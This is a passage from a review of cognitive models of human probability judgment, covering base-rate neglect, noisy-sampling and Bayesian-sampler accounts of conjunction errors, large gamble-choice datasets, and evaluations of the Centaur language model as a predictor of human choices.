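Several findings fit this explanation. The effect disappears if the common and rare combinations share no symptom, because nothing then creates the misleading expectation. In an eye-tracking experiment published in 2019, Don, Beesley and Livesey found that participants looked longer at C than at A for AC patients, but showed no such preference for AB patients.

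Other results fit less well. In several studies, people identified the disease more accurately from B alone than from C alone, which is odd if C has the stronger link. A later version of Kruschke's model can reproduce this difference, but only when the modeller weights it heavily in fitting the data.

Peter Juslin and colleagues proposed in 2001 that people know the common disease well, see that BC does not look like it, and choose the rare one by elimination. This account wrongly predicts the effect even when the diseases share no symptom. O'Bryan, Worthy and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect*, tested a compromise in which both similarity to the rare disease and dissimilarity to the common one count as evidence for the rare disease. In brain scans taken during the task, activity in the left rostrolateral prefrontal cortex,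 an area near the front of the brain that researchers associate with abstract reasoning, followed the model's measure of dissimilarity from trial to trial. This suggests that something like elimination contributes, though a correlation with brain activity does not show that it causes the choice.

The effect may also depend less on rarity than its name implies. Kruschke (2009) described a design in which people learn one combination earlier than the other, while both diseases occur equally often overall. People prefer the disease they learned later, an effect known as highlighting, which is hard to explain with models that depend on unequal base rates. NPLS would also have difficulty reproducing it, because batch training ignores order and so favors neither disease for BC when both are equally frequent.

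### Weakening the network that holds the base rates

Kharratzadeh and Shultz place the error after learning. In their model, one network learns the base rates and others learn how well the evidence fits each hypothesis. A further component, which they call an attention module, multiplies all the weights in a network by a factor *r* between 0 and 1:

new weight = *r*ᵗ × old weight

Here *t* is the number of times the factor *r* applies. A low *r* applied once represents a base rate that someone fails to recall or judges irrelevant. An *r* just below 1 applied many times represents slow forgetting.

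Smaller weights bring the outputs for all the hypotheses closer together. In the engineer–lawyer problem, a network without hidden units could represent the base rate of 30% by a total signal of −0.85 at its output. Halving the weights changes the signal to −0.42, which represents a base rate of 40%. With the likelihoods of 80% and 20% used earlier, the probability of "engineer" then rises from 63% to 72%. If *r* is 0, the network neglects the base rate completely and the probability is 80%.

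Kharratzadeh and Shultz's own simulation used 400 hypotheses with bell-shaped base rates. As they weakened the network, the distribution became flatter and its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose to the maximum of log₂ 400, or 8.64. The simulation confirms that weakening can produce any degree of base-rate neglect, but Kharratzadeh and Shultz did not compare its results with human judgments.

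They choose by hand both the factor and which network to weaken, and suggest keeping the factor for the evidence close to 1 because the evidence is recent. With the factors reversed, the same model would underuse the evidence and rely too much on base rates. The model would be more predictive if another measurement fixed *r*, such as a memory test for the base rates or the time since learning.

With *r* set to one third, a simple network of this kind gives 68%, 48%, 34% and 19% for the four symptoms in Gluck and Bower's first experiment. The students' estimates were 67%, 46%, 34% and 22%, so the network fits them better than the competing weights do.

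The second experiment is much harder to explain with the model. The base rate and the figures for symptoms 1 and 4 were the same as before, so the model's answers should not change, but the students' estimates moved to 54% for symptom 1 and 34% for symptom 4. A larger *r* would lower the model's answers for both symptoms, and even total neglect gives only 25% for symptom 4. The model could reach 34% by also weakening the evidence, but nothing in it explains why stronger signs elsewhere should weaken the evidence. Competition predicts the direction of both changes.

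### Learning which information to use

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to the evidence, which neither explanation handles well. Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman tried to explain both errors in *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020).

In one account, people estimate the posterior probability with a small network that takes in the base rate, the likelihoods and the evidence, rather than working through Bayes' rule afresh for each problem. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its answers as close as possible to those of Bayes' rule, averaged over the training problems. The network has too few hidden units to answer every problem correctly, so it becomes most accurate on the common kinds.

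The network learns to rely on evidence and neglect base rates if the evidence usually decides the answer during training, and to underuse the evidence if base rates usually decide it.

A simpler learner than theirs illustrates the principle. On the scale of log odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), Bayes' rule just adds a number for the base rate to a number for the evidence. Suppose a learner multiplies each number by a weight and pays a cost for large weights, as a stand-in for limited capacity. If the two numbers vary independently around zero, the best weight for each is

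*V* ÷ (*V* + *c*)

where *V* is the variance of that number across the practice problems and *c* is the cost. Suppose that *c* is 1 and that the evidence has a variance of 4 and the base rate a variance of 0.25. The learner then gives the evidence a weight of 0.8 and the base rate a weight of 0.2. In the engineer–lawyer example it answers 72%, when the correct answer is 63%. If the two variances are the other way round, it answers 40% to the same question.

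Dasgupta and colleagues applied their model to existing data on both kinds of error. They also used it to explain why one judgment can affect the next, why people reason less well when a conclusion conflicts with their beliefs, and how responses vary. The model's most distinctive prediction is that practice should change the direction of the error. In a new experiment, they varied whether the base rate or the evidence was more informative in the problems people received, and this changed which one people underused.

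This network is further from frequency data than the others because its inputs already include the probabilities. It explains how people combine probabilities, but not how they learn them from events. Its predictions also depend on past practice. An experimenter can control practice within a study, but nobody has a record of the decades of experience that participants bring with them. A modeller who guesses that experience to fit an old result is choosing a setting after seeing the result, much as Kharratzadeh and Shultz do with *r*.

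### When neglect should occur

Gluck and Bower derive base-rate neglect from their network's learning rule and the way they code symptoms, without a parameter that sets the size of the neglect. In their network, neglect occurs only when several cues compete and the question leaves some of them unspecified. But the network explains little about word problems, where people read the base rate rather than learn it from events.

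Dasgupta and colleagues derive base-rate neglect from limited capacity and practice, so their explanation extends to those problems. It predicts that two people will answer the same question differently if they have practised on different questions. Kharratzadeh and Shultz add neglect to a network that has already learned the base rates correctly. Their model gives a simple description of how large the neglect is, but doesn't specify when it should occur.

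Some models of synapses, the connections between neurons, also produce base-rate neglect. In 2010 Alireza Soltani and Xiao-Jing Wang simulated a circuit whose synapses have limited strength and change with reward. The synapses come to represent how likely each choice is to be correct given a cue, and the circuit combines several cues almost optimally. When the alternatives are not equally common, the circuit departs from Bayes' rule in a way that resembles base-rate neglect.

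A 2025 experiment on learning categories defined by speech sounds suggests that people's strategies also affect whether they neglect base rates. About a third of the participants who could state the relevant cue responded as though they were neglecting the base rates. Those who could not state it were more likely to respond at random or to match the base rates. If this holds more widely, deliberate problem-solving encourages neglect. Gluck and Bower's network would then need to represent whether a learner has noticed a rule, since it changes its weights in the same way for everyone who sees the same cases.

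## Experiments on stated probabilities: models that judge from a few samples

When experimenters ask people to state an event's probability as a number, the answers often break the rules of probability. People rate some conjunctions ("A and B") as more likely than one of their parts. Their estimates for the separate parts of an event can add up to more than their estimate for the whole, an effect called subadditivity. They also tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of common ones, which psychologists call conservatism.

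The best-known example of the conjunction fallacy comes from a 1983 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. In some versions, more than 80% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, point out that the fallacy also occurs when nobody has a typical member in mind, as with questions about imaginary aliens. Asking instead how many women in a group fit each description lowers the rate of the fallacy to between 20% and 40%.

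### Misreading memories

Costello and Watts propose that people estimate a probability correctly in principle, by counting the remembered cases that contain the event and dividing by the total. But each time they check a case, they have a small chance *d* of misreading it, in either direction. If the event occurs in a proportion *p* of the cases, the average estimate is

(1 − *d*)*p* + *d*(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

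Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 10 of them icy, and *d* is 0.1. On average, the person reads 9 of the icy days correctly and misreads 9 of the other 90 as icy, so the estimate is 18%. The errors don't cancel because a rare event has more non-occurrences than occurrences to misread. The average estimate is 82% for an event with a probability of 90%, and it stays at 50% for an event with a probability of 50%.

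The same formula produces subadditivity. Three mutually exclusive events with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% receive average estimates of 18%, 26% and 34%, which add up to 78%, but the average estimate that one of the three will happen is 58%. With *n* parts, the excess is (*n* − 1)*d*. The average estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to 100% (18% and 82%, for example), as they did in many earlier experiments.

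The conjunction fallacy comes from the scatter around these averages. If nearly all icy days are also cold, "icy" and "icy and cold" have almost the same probability, and two error-prone counts will often come out in the wrong order. This can happen up to half the time, which is still too rare to explain the Linda problem, so a later version of the model assumes more misreading for conjunctions. If the true probabilities are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller", and *d* is 0.1 for the first and 0.15 for the second, the average estimates are 14% and 17.8%. The averages are now in the wrong order, so the model predicts that most people will commit the fallacy.

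This repair works only for low probabilities. Above 50%, extra misreading lowers the estimate for the conjunction and makes the conjunction fallacy less common. *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people commit the fallacy in that range too.

### Combinations in which the noise should cancel

Costello and Watts tested their model with combinations of judgments that should be free of bias even when each judgment is biased. The main one is

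P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Probability theory requires this to be zero. The original model adds the same *d* to each of the four estimates, so the *d*s in the two positive terms cancel those in the two negative terms, and the average should still be zero.

In their first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland. In 49% of cases they committed the conjunction fallacy, and in 51% they committed the disjunction fallacy, rating "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts. Yet the combination averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. The individual values had a standard deviation of 27 points, so the judgments were coherent only on average.

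The model did less well in the second experiment, which had 66 participants and nine pairs of events. The same combination averaged −3.90. Another combination that should be zero, P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B), averaged 3.82. Treating the 594 values of each combination as independent puts both averages more than three standard errors from zero. Costello and Watts pool the two sets and report an average of −0.01, but this is close to zero only because the two deviations have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

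A higher rate of misreading for conjunctions and disjunctions could explain the misses. If the rate is higher by Δ, the first combination should average 2Δ × [P(A) + P(B) − 1], or −4 points when Δ is 0.05 and the two probabilities add up to 0.6. But the pooled average should then be Δ × [2P(A) − 1], which is zero only if the events in the A position have an average probability of one half. On this version of the model, the pooled average of −0.01 happens to be near zero because of the events chosen.

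Costello and Watts also calculated six combinations in which some noise should remain. Four of them, including P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A), should average *d*, and the other two should average 2*d*. The results clustered as predicted. These tests add less than they seem to, because they are arithmetically related to the earlier ones. The four differ from one another only by amounts built from the two combinations already described, and each of the remaining two is the sum of two of the four. Once the first two combinations are close to zero, the four must be nearly equal and the other two must be about twice as large.

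At least one rule of thumb produces such cancellation, although Costello and Watts argue that people who relied on rules of thumb would have no reason to produce it. Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and colleagues proposed in 2009 that people judge "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities with more weight on the lower one, and "A or B" with more weight on the higher one. For events of 20% and 80% and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this gives 38% for "and" and 62% for "or". These add up to 100%, as do the original 20% and 80%, so the first combination is exactly zero. The second is also zero if people judge the probability of "not B" as 100% minus the probability of B.

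Better evidence against averaging comes from the pairs of events for which people rarely commit the conjunction fallacy. An average lies between the ratings of the two events, so averaging predicts the fallacy for almost every pair unless random error removes it. If people averaged, those with noisier judgments should therefore commit fewer fallacies. Costello and Watts found the opposite, with a correlation of 0.57 between each person's noise and rate of conjunction fallacies. But part of this correlation results from how they estimated noise. They used the six combinations, and anyone who rates "A and B" above "A" automatically gets a high value on the example given above.

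### Correcting a small sample

Zhu and colleagues also assume that people count remembered or imagined cases, but they assume that people read each case correctly. The sample is small, however, and this causes a problem. If someone wonders whether they could knock a coconut off its stand at a fair and imagines a single, successful throw, they would have to conclude that success is certain.

In their model, the Bayesian sampler, people correct for this with a general prior belief about how probabilities are distributed. If *S* of the *N* sampled cases contain the event, the estimate is

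(*S* + β) ÷ (*N* + 2β)

This amounts to adding β imaginary occurrences and β imaginary non-occurrences to the sample. (This β describes the prior and is unrelated to the damping factor in NPLS.) When β is 1, every probability is equally likely beforehand, and a sample of one successful throw gives an estimate of two thirds. For an event with probability *p*, the average estimate is (*Np* + β) ÷ (*N* + 2β).

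With eight samples, a β of 1 and a true probability of 10%, the average is (0.8 + 1) ÷ 10, or 18%. The misreading model gave the same figure with *d* = 0.1. The two models' averages match for every true probability *p* if *d* = β ÷ (*N* + 2β), because then 1 − 2*d* = *N* ÷ (*N* + 2β) and the sampling model's average becomes (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*. For conjunctions and disjunctions, a smaller sample has the same effect on the average as extra misreading. Average judgments of these kinds therefore cannot distinguish the two models, however many people take part.

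The models still differ on whether conservatism is a fault. It is a fault if it comes from misreading, but the correction makes judgments more accurate. If every probability is equally likely beforehand and a person has only one sample, the average squared error is 0.167 for the raw frequency and 0.056 for the corrected estimate. Larger samples should make people more accurate and more coherent. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* uses the model to explain a link between accuracy and coherence, but claims only that the model is sufficient to produce it.

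Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is not fully rational. Someone who considers every probability equally likely for "A and B" and for "A and not B" cannot consistently do the same for "A", whose probability is the sum of the other two. A consistent prior would require a different correction for each kind of question and would make judgments coherent on average, but people's judgments are not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use one prior for everything because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or compound.

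### Telling noise from a prior

The two models differ on conditional probabilities. Suppose that 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the probability of ice on a frosty day is 80%. In Costello and Watts's model, a person counts the days they read as both icy and frosty, then divides by the number they read as frosty. With *d* = 0.1, these are 7.7% and 18% of all days, which gives an estimate of 43%. In the Bayesian sampler, the person thinks only of frosty days, takes the proportion that were icy and corrects it as usual, which gives 74%.

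Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about two pairs of closely related descriptions of English weather, "icy" and "frosty" for rare conditions and "normal" and "typical" for common ones. For each pair, they calculated four combinations of judgments that should average zero if misreading is the only problem. Seven of the eight results differed reliably from zero, in the directions that the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also fitted the average answers of 40 students best, while the misreading model fitted best for 18 and uncorrected frequencies for one.

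In another experiment, with 84 students and less closely related events, these combinations did not distinguish the two models, though the Bayesian sampler fitted 52 of the students better. Fits to the full spread of answers were mixed, and favoured the Bayesian sampler only when samples were small. Zhu and colleagues also note that a person could think of frosty days directly and still misread some of them. The two models would then also predict the same conditional probabilities, so the result counts against only one account of how noise enters these judgments.

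Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, found a more direct test in how much a person's answers vary when the same question comes up again. Consider an event that never occurs in any remembered case. A person who misreads cases will sometimes count one or two occurrences, so the estimate will vary. A person who reads correctly will always count zero and will always answer β ÷ (*N* + 2β). If *m* is the average answer, the variance is

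misreading: *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *N*

correction with a prior: [*m*(1 − *m*) − *d*(1 − *d*)] ÷ *N*

Sundh and colleagues analysed four experiments in which participants answered each question three times. In all four, the variance near the ends of the scale was lower than misreading alone allows. The estimated sample size, *N*, was about 3 in two experiments and between 6 and 7 in the other two. The estimates of β ranged from 0.24 to 0.35, which corresponds to a belief that most events are either very likely or very unlikely. Zhu and colleagues had earlier estimated a similar β, 0.27, from how often British texts use words such as "doubtful" and "likely".

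This is the best evidence for a correction after sampling, but it comes mostly from the group results. Only 76 of the 323 participants individually showed the effect reliably, although three answers per question give little power to detect it in one person. Participants may also have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would make their samples look larger than they were. The method cannot detect misreading that occurs alongside the correction, so both may occur.

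### Objections from a larger experiment

With a sample of *N* = 3 and β = 0.3, the model can give only the answers 8%, 36%, 64% and 92%, whereas people use the whole scale. Zhu and colleagues reply that people add further noise when they turn a sample into a number. Huang and colleagues object that the model also needs a fresh sample for every question, because if people reused one sample for "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", the second count could never exceed the first. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the conjunction fallacy is, puzzlingly, most common when people compare the two statements side by side, which is when reusing a sample would be easiest.

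Huang and colleagues collected 78 judgments from each of 1,162 people about election results in US states. They report that people systematically overestimated probabilities. Neither sampling model can produce a general overestimate, because both pull low and high probabilities equally towards 50%, so the estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100% on average. A prior that favoured "yes" over "no" would allow a general overestimate, but it would need its own justification.

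Huang and colleagues' alternative uses the rules of probability from quantum theory, in which the order of two questions can matter. Considering whether Linda is a feminist changes the state of mind in which a person then considers whether she is a bank teller, so people can judge "feminist and bank teller" more probable than "bank teller" alone. A second process gradually turns this internal probability into a response. Adding order effects to the model significantly improved its fit for 576 participants, about half of the total. The dispute is unresolved, and *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, which compares people with a language model, still treats noisy classical probability and quantum probability as rival families of explanation.

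### Samples that depend on one another

Both sampling models assume that each case comes to mind independently, but people's thoughts are more connected. Someone naming animals, for example, tends to follow one farm animal with another. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) proposes that people generate possibilities with a process like Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which each new possibility is usually close to the last. A long chain gives accurate probabilities wherever it starts, but a short one stays near its starting point.

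A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an event covers 60% of all possibilities, and each new thought has an 80% chance of staying on the same side as the last one and is otherwise a fresh draw. The next five thoughts give an average estimate of 82% after a start inside the event and 28% after a start outside it. With 100 thoughts, the estimates differ much less, at 62% and 58%. If a question supplies the starting point, the result is anchoring, where the final judgment shifts towards the first suggestion.

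The wording of a question can also supply a starting point. People judge "death from heart attack, cancer or another natural cause" as more probable than "death from natural causes", though the two mean the same. If the question lists rare natural causes instead, they judge the longer description as less probable. Misreading cannot explain this, because the person makes only one judgment and the event is the same.

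In the chain model, the difference arises because MCMC only sometimes accepts a move to a less probable possibility. A chain that starts at a common natural cause, such as heart attack, tends to stay there and count it repeatedly. A chain that starts at a rare natural cause soon moves to something likelier, which may be an accident or another cause outside the category. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects with the same experimental procedure. The results only partly supported their predictions about time pressure and mental load, which should shorten the chain.

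The dependence also explains why averaging a person's guess with their own second guess improves it less than averaging it with someone else's. The second guess partly repeats the errors of the first.

In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) extended this approach from probability judgments to choices, confidence and response times. The model's rule for when to stop sampling depends on the task, according to *Simulations of the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a guide to the samplr software for running the model. This partly answers Huang and colleagues' complaint that earlier models fix the sample size in advance. Modellers also have more to specify: where the chain starts, how far it moves and when it stops.

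### Memory models and trained networks

MINERVA-DM, which Michael Dougherty and colleagues published in 1999, explains some of the same errors by similarity. It stores an imperfect record of each experience and estimates an event's probability by counting the records that are similar enough to it. Suppose a person remembers 100 women, of whom 40 are feminists, 5 are bank tellers and 3 are both. Another 39 match only one half of the description "feminist bank teller". If one in five of these seems similar enough to count, the person counts about 11 feminist bank tellers, even though only 5 of the women are bank tellers.

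Costello and Watts object that false matches always increase MINERVA-DM's estimates, so the model cannot explain why people sometimes rate "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts, or why estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. This objection goes too far, because imperfect records could also make some true matches fail the similarity test, which would lower the estimates for common events. Costello and Watts themselves list MINERVA-DM among the models that explain conservatism, which requires it to lower those estimates. A stronger objection is that the model has many adjustable parameters, including how strict the similarity test is and how much detail the records lose.

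PASS, Peter Sedlmeier's model from the 1990s, is closer to the networks trained on frequency data. It processes events one at a time and strengthens the connections between features that occur together. A cue then activates the features associated with it, and the model converts that activation into a judgment of frequency or probability. PASS has no separate records to count, so its errors must come from what it has learned or from the conversion.

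Incomplete learning alone can produce conservatism in a network. With a starting output of 0.5 and a learning rate of θ, Estes's formula for the average after *n* events, which also describes a delta-rule network, becomes

(1 − *k*)*p* + *k* ÷ 2, where *k* = (1 − θ)ⁿ

This is the same formula as in the two sampling models, with *d* equal to half of *k*. With a learning rate of 0.1, a network that has seen 15 events gives an average estimate of about 18% for an event whose true probability is 10%. A formula that fits people's average judgments is therefore compatible with misreading, a prior, or a learner who has seen too few events.

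Variability helps to separate these explanations. If a trained network drew a few samples from its output and reported their frequency, the variance would be *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *N*, as in the misreading model. Sundh and colleagues found evidence of lower variance than this near the ends of the scale, which also counts against incomplete learning as the whole explanation.

### Where the samples come from

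The sampling models start from probabilities that a person already has. To fit their data, Zhu and colleagues estimated three underlying probabilities for each pair of weather events from the judgments themselves. The fit therefore tests whether a person's answers relate to each other as the model predicts, but not whether the model can predict that someone will think England is icy on 10% of days rather than 30%.

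A network trained on a record of days could supply those probabilities, and the Bayesian sampler could then turn them into stated estimates. This suits repeated events such as the weather, but it is less clear what would supply the samples for a one-off election or for Linda, whom nobody has met. Sampling theorists say that people imagine such cases, which requires a model of the world detailed enough to generate them. Sundh and colleagues add that misreading makes less sense here, because errors in recall need not affect imagined events.

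An experiment could test the combination by showing people a series of events whose frequencies the experimenters set, and varying both the length of the series and the time allowed for each answer. If conservatism comes from incomplete learning, a longer series should reduce it. If it comes from correcting a small mental sample, more time to answer should reduce it, even when the series is the same.

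## Networks trained on large data sets of choices and text

Many of the experiments described so far used only a few problems, and several models fitted the results about equally well. Data sets with thousands of problems can distinguish between more theories, and are large enough to train a neural network directly on people's choices.

A network trained on people's choices is designed to match them, so its accuracy on new choices mainly shows how predictable people are. Researchers can use that accuracy as a standard for judging simpler theories. Networks trained on arithmetic or ordinary text raise the separate question of whether human-looking behaviour can come from the statistics of what a learner has seen.

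### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. In each problem, people chose between two gambles after seeing the possible payoffs and their probabilities.

Suppose that one gamble pays 4 points with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, while the other pays 3 points for certain. The first has the higher expected value, 3.2 points against 3. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff *x* with a subjective value *u*(*x*). If *u* is the square root, the first gamble is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the second 1.73, so the certain payoff wins. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability *p* with a subjective weight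 π(*p*). The value of a gamble is then the sum of *u*(*x*) × π(*p*) over its outcomes, and

P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−η(value of A − value of B)))

where η plays much the same role as the damping factor in NPLS.

Theorists usually pick a formula for *u* and another for π. Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn these functions from the choices, then relaxed the theory's constraints step by step. The table gives the share of problems on which each model predicted the gamble that most people chose.

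| What the model could learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A subjective value for each payoff (expected utility) | 81.41% |
| The same, plus a weight for each probability (prospect theory) | 82.33% |
| Any function of all the payoffs and probabilities in both gambles | 84.81% |
| A mixture of two value functions and two weighting functions | 84.15% |

The least constrained model correctly predicts the majority choice in about 34 more problems per thousand than the most constrained model. This measure understates the improvement because it ignores the size of the majority. The researchers relied more on the squared error between predicted and actual choice rates. By that measure, the largest gain came when they let the value of one gamble depend on what the other gamble offered. None of 21 other well-known theories outperformed prospect theory.

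The unconstrained network predicts choices well but does little to explain why people make them. Peterson and colleagues therefore looked for problems on which it did much better than the classic theories. Many involved a gamble whose outcomes were all worse than those of the alternative, or a choice between a likely loss and high uncertainty.

These cases led them to the mixture in the last row of the table. It has two value functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that gives small probabilities too much weight. Two more networks take both gambles as input and set the proportions of the mixture. If one gamble is worse in every outcome, the model instead predicts a small, fixed probability that people will choose it.

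The result is only partly a theory in the ordinary sense, since neural networks still select which function applies when. But the functions are easy to interpret, and the mixture predicts almost as well as the unconstrained network. The weighting that best predicts choices depends on the problem, which suggests that people don't distort probabilities in one fixed way when they choose. People mostly read these probabilities on a screen, so the study provides little evidence about how they learn probabilities from events.

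Theories designed by people predicted better than the networks when the data sets were only as large as those in earlier studies. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets may have kept psychological theories simpler than behaviour requires.

### Centaur

Centaur extends this approach from gambles to psychology experiments in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, by continuing its training on a new data set called Psych-101. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, all written out as text. Some of the experiments involve gambles or slot machines. In another, people learn from feedback which cards signal rain, much as Gluck and Bower's students learned which symptoms signal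 a disease.

Each transcript gives the instructions and then, trial by trial, what the participant saw, chose and learned about the outcome. Fine-tuning left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained additional weights, which numbered 0.15% as many as the originals. The loss included only errors in predicting the participant's responses.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments outside the training data, including a familiar game with a new cover story, a slot-machine game with three options, and questions from a law school admission test. The table converts their main results into the average probability that each model gave to the choices people actually made. (These are geometric averages, which follow directly from the log scores that the researchers report.)

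| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Even a perfect model can score low on this scale. If a player in the game with the lights predicts green at random on 70% of trials, a model that assigns a 70% probability to green on every trial gives the player's choices a geometric mean probability of only 54%.

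Centaur beat the specialized psychological models in all but one of the familiar experiments, but the comparison was not quite even. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, whereas here the models were tested on people they had not been fitted to. Centaur could adapt to a new person during the test because its input included that person's earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and leave the theory itself to later research. They illustrate how the model could help with an experiment in which participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, proposed that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this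 rule did not, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a better expert. A weighted average of the two rules, counting positive ratings and following the better expert, is easy to understand and fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

People often repeat their earlier choices, so a model that sees those choices can use them to predict the next one. If someone repeats the previous choice 90% of the time, a model that knows only this, and nothing about the task, gives their choices an average probability of 72%.

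Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such regularities. In their tests, Centaur outperformed specialized models even when the input described no task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the input for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted, and when they were replaced with an order to answer "J" every time. Given only the sequence of choices, Centaur beat the specialized models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial cues.

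The false instruction to always press J is a weak test of this, because Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the rest of the transcript showed a participant who did not always press J. Deleting the instructions also left in place the description of every trial, including the outcomes, and a reader could often work out the task from that. Liu and Ding themselves report that Centaur did best on all four tasks with the original text.

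Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, carried out a broader test. They fine-tuned smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed information from the input in stages. Their measure is

retention = (chance error − error with reduced input) ÷ (chance error − error with full input)

It equals 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The table shows the averages for eight models on 27 experiments.

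| Input | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| No instructions, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Little more than the history of choices | −0.26 |

The models therefore depended heavily on what participants saw and won, and much less on the instructions. Oh and Gobet accept that history alone can be enough for some tasks, including two that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not for most.

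This is good evidence that a model with the full transcript uses its content. It is weaker evidence about how much the history of choices could explain, because the models were trained on full transcripts and then tested on a kind of text they had never seen. A negative score means they did worse than guessing, which a model trained on histories alone could easily avoid. Training one would show how well repetition and similar habits predict choices.

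Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly mattered for familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. They take this as a sign that the models are close to the noise ceiling, the best prediction that the randomness in people's responses allows. If so, a psychologist could use a small model to find out how much a theory could be improved. But a model's accuracy shows only that behaviour is at least that predictable. Models trained on the same kind of data with the same method could all miss the same regularity.

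On 18 new experiments, the larger models did clearly better, with no sign of a ceiling. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. The estimated ceiling is therefore useful only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

Centaur transfers to new tasks to some extent. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built a larger data set with 208,021 participants and tested Centaur on tasks it was not trained on. Fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. This counters the claim that Centaur has only memorized its training experiments, but it doesn't show which information the predictions depend on.

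### Centaur as a simulated participant

Binz and colleagues suggest that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people. To do this, Centaur has to make a whole series of choices, with its own earlier choices as input. This is harder than predicting one choice at a time. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials, but given its own choices as input, it will choose the same option every time.

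Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on a game with two slot machines. One paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials these rates swapped. People and animals change their choices within several trials of such a swap. Centaur shifted only weakly on average. In some runs it kept choosing the machine that had paid off more often before the swap, and in others it chose almost at random. Llama without the psychological training predicted choices less accurately in this game but adapted better to the swap.

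For the prediction part of this test, Namazova and colleagues generated the choices with a delta-rule learner instead of using human data, so Centaur's good score shows only that it could predict that learner. This limitation doesn't affect the finding that Centaur failed to adapt, because that finding is based on Centaur's own choices.

In a second game, people get either one free choice or six. They explore more when they have six, since they can still use what they learn. Centaur's choices did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that it earned about as much as people in the same game (54.1 points against 52.8) and had a similar tendency to try the less familiar machine. Both results can be true because a model can match people's average reward and average exploration without adjusting its choices to the number of choices left.

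Centaur also did poorly on a card-sorting test that was outside its training data and in which the correct rule changes without warning. It made many more errors than people did, both by continuing to use an old rule and by switching away from a correct one.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nothing in the Centaur model corresponds to basic human limits, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour. A model of probability learning needs such limits to explain why people make the errors they do after seeing only a few events.

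### Networks small enough to read

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) also fit networks to choices, but they aim to recover the strategy behind the choices. A recurrent network carries its activity from one trial to the next, which gives it a memory. If that memory consists of only one or two numbers, researchers can plot how each outcome changes them.

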